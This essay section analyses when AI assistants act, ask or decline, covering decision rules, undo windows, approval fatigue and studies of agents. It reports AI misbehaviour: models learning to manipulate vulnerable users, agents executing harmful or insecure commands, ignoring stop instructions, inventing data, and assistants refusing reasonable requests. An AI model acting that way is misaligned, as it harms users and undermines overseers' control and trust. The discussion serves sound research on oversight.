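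The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that makes any chosen explanation short. Assistants could still guess well. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions about goals and biases, and a language model trained on their writing has probably picked up many of them. But those assumptions are value judgments that no one can confirm from Leo's record. Bernheim and Rangel similarly found that someone has to decide which choices count.

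Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a well-meaning company can go wrong by treating behavior as preference. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, if an item in a feed appeals to an impulsive part of the user, the user automatically continues to the next item. Otherwise, a thoughtful part decides whether to stay.

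Suppose a user wants to see five items on average, each worth $2 to her, and gets nothing from any after that. Every item she views takes time worth $1. The table shows what happens as more of the items appeal to impulse.

| Share of items that appeal to impulse | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | $5 |
| 50% | 6 | $4 |
| 80% | 9 | $1 |
| 90% | 14 | −$4 |

A company that took longer sessions as a sign of happier users would keep moving down the table. In the last row, a user who foresees the result stops opening the app. Longer sessions can be a good sign, for example if better content makes her want eight items instead of five. But session length alone doesn't show which has happened. An assistant would have the same problem if its developer trained it on how often people come back or accept its suggestions.

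Users can try to correct such a system by changing what they click on, but this takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone who works best with calm music but listens for longer once livelier music starts. Suppose she listens for 40 minutes when she accepts lively music and for 10 when she accepts calm music. A service that maximizes listening time will then offer her calm music only if she always accepts it and accepts lively music less than a quarter of the time. The paper also finds that a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click, can make the system much easier to steer. An assistant can get such a signal by asking the user.

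### A rule for a single request

Let q be the chance that a request is mistaken, L the loss if the assistant carries out a mistaken request, and G the gain if it carries out a right one. Asking costs the user c and exposes a mistake with probability d. The average values of three of the assistant's options are

act: (1 − q)G − qL

ask: (1 − q)G − q(1 − d)L − c

decline: 0.

Asking therefore beats acting at once if

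qdL > c,

and declining beats acting only if

qL > (1 − q)G.

Suppose Maya asks an assistant to delete a folder, and there is a 2 percent chance that she has named the wrong one. Deleting the right folder is worth $20 to her, and deleting the wrong one would cost her $500. A question costs her $1 in time and annoyance and has an even chance of exposing a mistake. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5, which is more than $1, so the assistant should ask. It should not decline, because acting has an expected gain of $19.60 and an expected loss of $10.

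The table keeps the other figures and varies q.

| Chance of a mistake | Act | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $18.96 | $18.46 | 0 |
| 2% | $9.60 | $13.60 | 0 |
| 5% | −$6.00 | $5.50 | 0 |
| 10% | −$32.00 | −$8.00 | 0 |

If the chance of a mistake, q, is 5 percent, declining is better than acting, but asking is better than both. Asking is best whenever q is between 0.4 percent and about 7 percent, so the assistant needs only a rough estimate of q. If it couldn't estimate q even roughly, it would need a rule based on worst cases or regret. The stakes also matter. If Maya orders a $6 sandwich and a mistake would waste the whole price, asking prevents an average loss of only 6 cents, which doesn't justify its $1 cost.

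### Undoing and delaying

The assistant could also delete the folder at once but keep a copy for 30 days. This creates an undo window, a period in which the user can easily reverse an action. Suppose Maya would notice 60 percent of mistakes in time and spend $10 worth of effort reversing each one. The expected loss from mistakes is then 0.02 × (0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $500) = $4.12, compared with $6 for asking first without an undo window, including the cost of the question, and $10 for deleting the folder without asking or keeping a copy.

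Doing both might be better still, but only if the two safeguards catch different mistakes. If the question exposes half of all mistakes, whether or not Maya would have noticed them later, the expected loss falls to $3.06. If it exposes only mistakes she would have noticed anyway, it saves an average of 10 cents and costs $1.

Delay is most useful against impulses. Suppose Maya's 2 percent chance of a mistake is split evenly between slips or misreadings, 90 percent of which a question exposes, and impulses, only 10 percent of which it exposes. The question still exposes half of all mistakes on average, but nine-tenths of those that remain are impulses. If four in five impulses fade overnight, waiting a day after Maya says yes prevents another $3.60 in losses on average. Deleting a folder a day later probably costs her less than that, but buying a plane ticket a day later might cost her $50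 more.

### Deferring to a user who also makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a similar choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot that is unsure whether an action would be good for a person can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is at least as good as acting or switching off, because the person allows good actions and blocks bad ones. In Maya's case, a free question that she always answered correctly would raise the average value from $9.60 to $19.60. The robot's reason to defer comes from its uncertainty, since a robot that was certain what the person wanted would gain nothing by proposing.

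That reason is weaker if people also make mistakes when asked. The rule above accounts for Maya approving a mistaken request, but she might also drop a correct one, perhaps because the question arrives while she is asleep and the job never gets done. With the figures above, asking becomes worse than acting if it leaves more than about a fifth of correct requests undone.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to infer what the person wants. The obedient robot can't do better than the person giving the orders. The second robot can, if the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of their preferences is right. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may disobey an order that was correct. For example, Maya may want the folder deleted because it contains photos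 of a former partner, but an assistant that considers only storage space and the cost of replacing files would see no good reason to delete it. Asking Maya is less risky than refusing, because she can tell the assistant what it has overlooked.

### When the user's wishes change

So far, L and G have been fixed amounts. But a person may value the same outcome differently over time, and the assistant may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore her earlier request and order fast food.

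Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an assistant in such cases and find a flaw in each. One goal is to satisfy whatever preferences the person has at each moment. Suppose a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Seeing the first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth +100. The total is positive by the third, so a system with this goal would convert him.

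Judging everything by the person's final preferences makes manipulation even easier, because Bob's original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues note that developers come close to this when they train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery. Judging by the person's initial preferences instead means that if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him believing even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

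Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal resembles the unambiguous choice relation P*. An assistant's behavior is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. The assistant then picks an acceptable behavior for which no acceptable alternative is better by one set of preferences without being worse by another. This rules out converting Bob. In Leo's case, it would rule out both the ban and the hour's wait, since each makes him worse off by his evening preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule often permits only inaction.

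If the assistant does nothing when Alice asks for a burger, it follows her original wish and overrules her current one, so inaction isn't neutral either. Carroll and colleagues describe their baseline as a world without the system. In that world, Alice might order the burger on her phone in two minutes, so ordering it for her would hardly change anything. They acknowledge it is hard to say what doing nothing means in practice.

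Later experiments suggest that the danger of manipulation is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked only typical conversations could easily miss this.

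### Do agents stop when they should?

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models as agents that operate a computer. They wrote 90 tasks that an agent should not simply carry out as instructed. Another language model judged whether each agent intended to carry out the task anyway and whether it succeeded. In a check of 48 runs, its judgments agreed with human ones about 94 percent of the time.

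| Problem with the request | Example | Agent meant to go ahead | Agent carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | Share meeting notes that contain private remarks | 81% | 53% |
| Missing details | Run "the script" when there are two, one of which deletes files | 74% | 43% |
| Contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by giving everyone access to them | 87% | 29% |

Agents meant to go ahead in 81 percent of tasks and succeeded in 41 percent. Some agents caused less harm only because they were less capable. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, meant to go ahead in 89 percent of tasks but succeeded in only 18 percent.

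Telling agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced the average from 81 to 61 percent. Claude Opus 4 fell much further, from 63 to 21 percent. But agents did not always stop when they noticed a problem. In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then typed the command for the insecure ones.

These figures don't show how often agents make such errors in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably caused trouble. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

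The test also penalizes agents for carrying out flawed requests but not for refusing sound ones, and asymmetric paternalism is concerned with both errors. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score but be useless to anyone with a settled wish. A better test would pair each flawed request with a similar sound one and count needless refusals too. The test also provides little evidence about whether agents ask good questions, because their options at each step were to act or to declare the task finished or failed.

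*HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon and colleagues (2025), uses simulated requests to measure six ways an assistant can support a person's control over their own life, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models had the highest overall score but the lowest on avoiding manipulation of values, so an assistant that does well on one measure may do poorly on another.

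### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should handle such requests. *SpecEval* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed set of guidelines, with Anthropic's constitution, a set of principles used to train its Claude models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticized Anthropic for letting the model balance competing principles itself, which leaves the model's intended behavior unclear when values conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains how Claude should handle many such conflicts, though it still relies heavily on Claude's judgment.

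Under the 2026 constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the person asking, Claude should generally lean toward that person's autonomy. During long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid waiting for an answer, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But it should take special care with destructive actions, because stopping to confirm is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. This is close to the rule above, which favors asking when L is large and relying on undo when c is large.

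Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should similarly weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the burden of asking. Often they should give their best guess and state their assumptions, but confirming matters more when an error would have serious consequences. If the user seems to be making a mistake, the model should raise the concern and then be willing to go along with the user's decision. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI expanded its guidance on delusional and manic behavior in October 2025 and added a section on respecting people's real-world ties. Someone in a manic episode is more likely than usual to make a request they will regret, so more caution makes sense.

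Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models on September 14, 2026. The draft runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft isn't yet using it to train models. The company plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version from 2027 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

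*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the main rules of Microsoft's draft code. The code ranks first, followed by the policies of the businesses that deploy the model, and then users' preferences. A model must accept interruption and shutdown. When it works autonomously, it must have an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past it without new authorization. It must tell people about operations with lasting effects before it runs them, and it should fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code.

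The last rule seems stricter than the decision rule, under which a large enough G would justify almost any risk. But Microsoft's main aim is to keep humans in control of AI, not to protect users from their own choices. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says the company wants AI that works within limits and isn't highly autonomous. A model that escapes control can harm many people besides the user, so this restriction doesn't need a paternalistic justification. The rule about lasting operations fits the decision rule better, because it puts warnings on the actions that are hardest to undo.

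### Is it paternalistic to question an adult?

Maya might object that she didn't ask for a guardian. She is an adult and the folder is hers. Questioning her implies that she doesn't know what she is doing, and refusing treats her as if she had no right to decide. The assistant may also know little about what the folder means to her. Because the same few models serve hundreds of millions of people, a developer's view of what counts as a mistake could affect far more people than most paternalistic laws do.

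This objection has little force against checking for slips and misreadings. Even Mill thought it acceptable to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, Maya doesn't want to delete the wrong folder, and an assistant that asks which folder she means is trying to carry out her decision, not change it.

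It is stronger when the assistant understands the request but thinks it unwise. Asking leaves the decision to Maya, so it does little harm if the assistant raises its concern once and then accepts her answer. Repeating the question or making her justify herself would be harder to defend. Declining imposes the assistant's judgment on her, and is much easier to justify when the person likely to be harmed is someone else.

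The assistant's limits may be easier to justify if Maya chose it and can switch to another. This justification is weak if her employer chose it, or if every developer sets similar limits.

The developer's own interests also matter, as they do with sludge. A company may get bad publicity when its assistant deletes somebody's files but lose little when the assistant refuses a reasonable request. Suppose it counts Maya's possible $500 loss in full but only a tenth of her $20 gain. With a 2 percent chance of a mistake, acting would then score −$8.04, asking −$4.04 and declining zero, so the company would have the assistant decline, even though asking is best for Maya. A company that earns money from each completed task might instead have its assistant ask too rarely.

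Letting people set the assistant's level of caution answers much of the objection. Maya could tell it never to ask about files but always to ask about payments over $200. But like other forms of self-selection, these settings don't protect people who wrongly think they don't need help.

They also bring back Alice's problem, because someone acting on an impulse can switch the protection off. One solution is for stricter settings to take effect immediately and looser ones the next day. If Alice really has changed her mind about fast food, the assistant will order it for her starting tomorrow, and she can still order the burger herself tonight.

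## Confirmation prompts and undo windows in AI assistants

At a confirmation prompt, an assistant shows the user an action it is about to take and waits for them to approve or refuse it. If Maya's assistant asks before deleting her folder, she can answer in a second or two. Many prompts also let the user approve every later action of the same kind.

The decision rule assumed that question had a 50% chance of exposing a mistake. This may be about right for someone who sees one prompt a week. But an assistant that writes software can run hundreds of commands in a session, and its user may have to approve many of them.

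### Why people stop reading prompts

People pay less attention to a signal that appears often and rarely matters, an effect psychologists call habituation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on security warnings. In that research, few users attended to or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The design of a warning also made a large difference, so inattention isn't inevitable.

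Approval fatigue is the same habit with AI assistants, where people who have seen many prompts start approving them without reading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

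Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar drift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 percent, while comments fell by 22 percent. Some of the extra trust could have been deserved, since the AI's code may have improved. But the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments, which looks more like habituation.

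Skimming isn't entirely foolish. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns something dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 999 times.

### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's assistant for programmers, approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them before starting work.

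To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic was also studying its own product and reported the results in an announcement that argued for replacing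 prompts. In a blog post on the results, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the replacement for prompts. Automated checks now make many of the decisions that assistants used to ask users to make.

People did much better in a shorter and simpler test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. One group approved or refused each of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 60 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 percent of the actions the task required. The prompts were few and written in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused,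 so reading them was worthwhile. Even so, 35 percent of the group let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

### What a prompt is worth

The table applies the decision rule to Maya's folder, with its 2 percent chance of a $500 mistake.

| Chance that the prompt exposes the mistake | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|
| 50% (the earlier assumption) | $5.00 |
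| 17% (testers early in a session) | $1.70 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $1.36 |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | $0.50 |

Based on the testers' average, asking is barely worth the $1 it costs Maya, and after 50 prompts the assistant would do better not to ask.

A 2 percent chance of a mistake is high for routine work. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action and that each prompt takes five seconds to answer. If users catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions, they have to answer about 7,350 prompts to avert one harm, which takes about ten hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth roughly $200, still less than the $500 loss it prevents. If they catch only 5 percent, averting one harm takes about 28 hours, or $560, which is more than the loss.

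Five seconds is probably too low. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, and neither figure includes the effort of returning to whatever the prompt interrupted.

Each needless prompt also makes users less likely to notice later ones, just as each unimportant disclosure makes people less likely to read the important one. If repetition explains the whole decline from 17 to 5 percent, removing 50 routine prompts would more than triple the chance that a user notices the prompt about a dangerous action.

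Tired users may also turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove some duplicate files. Cursor later deleted 90 percent of the project.

### Asking at better moments

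An assistant could ask for confirmation less often and choose when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for choosing when. In the model, each step of a task has some chance of going wrong, and a wrong step spoils everything after it. When the user finds a problem at a checkpoint, she goes back to the last point she approved, looks for the first wrong step and corrects it. The assistant then redoes the work from there. Working backward from the end of the task, the model finds the checkpoints that minimize the total expected time for all this.

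Suppose a task has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the assistant makes an error at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the assistant has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the assistant has to redo only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the error comes at step 8, the check after step 4 takes up the user's time without reducing the work to be redone.

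In an experiment with 48 participants, the model's checkpoints made tasks 13.54 percent faster than a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29 percent when the error came early but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

The tasks were simulations, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to stay alert. The model also includes only time, so a wrong item in a shopping basket and a wrong bank transfer would count the same if both took a minute to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include factors besides time and require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the assistant is.

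Another option is to ask about the plan instead of each step, which some systems already do, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people think about plans, although many of those rejections were probably changes of mind rather than attempts to avoid harm. A plan is also easier to judge than a command. Maya might not notice an error in a file path, but she would notice a plan to delete every folder older than a year.

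A plan can't cover decisions that come up later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used an assistant to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. When the assistant couldn't find the price for a child, it usually made one up, which no plan would have mentioned.

Setting rules in advance had disappointing results. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group without rules. The reason is unclear, but setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

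Experienced users seem to supervise differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the assistant more often. An easy way to stop the assistant doesn't burden deliberate users, but it helps only people who are watching.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

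Most confirmation prompts in coding assistants show a raw command on a single line. The user has to work out what the command will do, and sometimes can't. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

Hossain and colleagues tested prompts that state the consequence. In one example, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The new prompt repeats the user's restriction and shows that the assistant built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

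Each of 80 volunteers judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests using one of four kinds of prompt. The table leaves out a version of the prompt that added only the command's details.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

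Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log contained the same facts as the consequence prompt, and the difference in unsafe approvals between the two could be due to chance.

Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which makes the consequence prompt look more attractive than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the study. Compared with a conventional prompt, the consequence prompt stops about 6 more unsafe requests but also about 57 more legitimate ones. If each harm costs $500 and each blocked legitimate request loses $20, the consequence prompt saves about $3,100 and loses about $1,100, plus nearly five hours of extra reading. If only 2 of the 1,000 are unsafe, it saves about $310 and loses about $1,160. The loss may be smaller, because a user who wrongly refuses can often ask again. Still, such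 prompts make most sense before unusually risky actions.

### Making actions reversible

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source assistant to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Confirmation was the right safeguard, but it existed only as an instruction that the assistant could fail to follow.

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes the instruction had dropped out of its working memory during a long session. Among the cases of harm where the outcome was known, 31 percent were easy to repair, 29 percent took substantial effort, and 40 percent involved some permanent loss. People are more likely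 to report disasters than small accidents, so the 40 percent figure probably overstates how often the damage is permanent.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system in which an agent's changes remain provisional until the user accepts them. After each command, the system shows the agent which files changed and lets it restore an earlier version. They tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it treated the damage as part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes. Without the file system, it caused the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks.

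The system also interrupted the user less often. On 112 routine tasks, it needed an average of 0.4 answers per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and its success rate was about the same. But a program gave those answers, so the test doesn't show how carefully people would review the changes at the end. Someone who accepts them all without looking loses the protection, which is a reason to keep the old versions for a few weeks.

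An undo window can be far better than a prompt. Asking Maya before deleting her folder has a 13.6 percent chance of exposing a mistake and leaves an expected loss of $9.64, including the cost of the question. Keeping a copy for 30 days leaves an expected loss of $4.12, as calculated earlier. That figure assumes she notices 60 percent of mistakes in time, but keeping the copy would still be better than asking if she noticed only 4 percent.

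But some actions are hard to reverse or can't be reversed at all.

| Action | How to make it reversible | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or change a file | Keep the old version | Little, if the user notices in time |
| Send a message | Hold it briefly before sending | Nobody can make the recipient forget it |
| Make a payment | Hold it, or choose a refundable booking | A refund may depend on the seller or the bank |
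| Read or share a password | Not possible, so ask first | The owner can change the password, but a thief may already have used it |

Holding each message for a minute makes even users who meant to send it wait, whereas keeping an old version of a file only uses some of their storage space.

### Noticing errors and repairing them

An undo window helps only if someone notices the error before the window closes. In the aquarium task, 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The assistant had guessed the child's price in six of them, and only half of those users noticed.

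Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used it and an ordinary display to judge whether finished answers were right. They found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent with the ordinary one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the ordinary display. The study was small, and all the participants worked for a large technology firm. Still, it suggests that a neat summary can make people feel they have checked an answer, so they let the undo window close.

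Once someone finds the harm, the assistant may be able to help repair it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that posts a spreadsheet of confidential employee data in a company-wide chat. To repair the damage, it deletes the message, checks who still has access, and shares the file again in the right place. This limits the harm, but coworkers who have already read the data still know it.

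Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between written repair plans. People generally preferred quick plans that dealt with the main problem to more thorough ones, but they often disagreed. Agreement between two people judging the same plans was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People preferred the repairs chosen by a model trained on these judgments to the unaided assistant's about two-thirds of the time. Since people disagree so much, an assistant should probably ask before making a large repair, and someone who has just discovered the damage is likely to read the prompt.

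### Ranking the safeguards

No study has compared all these safeguards, so the order below is a judgment. It starts with the safeguards that most help users who are making a mistake, relative to the burden on users who are choosing deliberately.

| Safeguard | Help to mistaken users | Cost to deliberate users |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Undo window | Large, if they notice in time | Almost none |
| 2. Consequence prompt before irreversible actions only | Fairly large | About half a minute each time, and some wrong refusals |
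| 3. Approval of the plan | Moderate, but misses later decisions | One short reading per task |
| 4. Timed checkpoints | Moderate, mostly for early errors | A few checks per task |
| 5. Repair after harm | Uncertain and often partial | None |
| 6. Prompt before every step | Small, and smaller as prompts accumulate | Hours of attention for each harm averted |

Repair ranks low even though it doesn't burden deliberate users, because the evidence so far shows which repairs people prefer but not how much they restore. It is still worth having alongside the other safeguards. Confirmation prompts and undo windows work best together, since an assistant that can undo most of its actions needs to ask only about the few it can't, and a user who rarely sees a prompt is more likely to read it.
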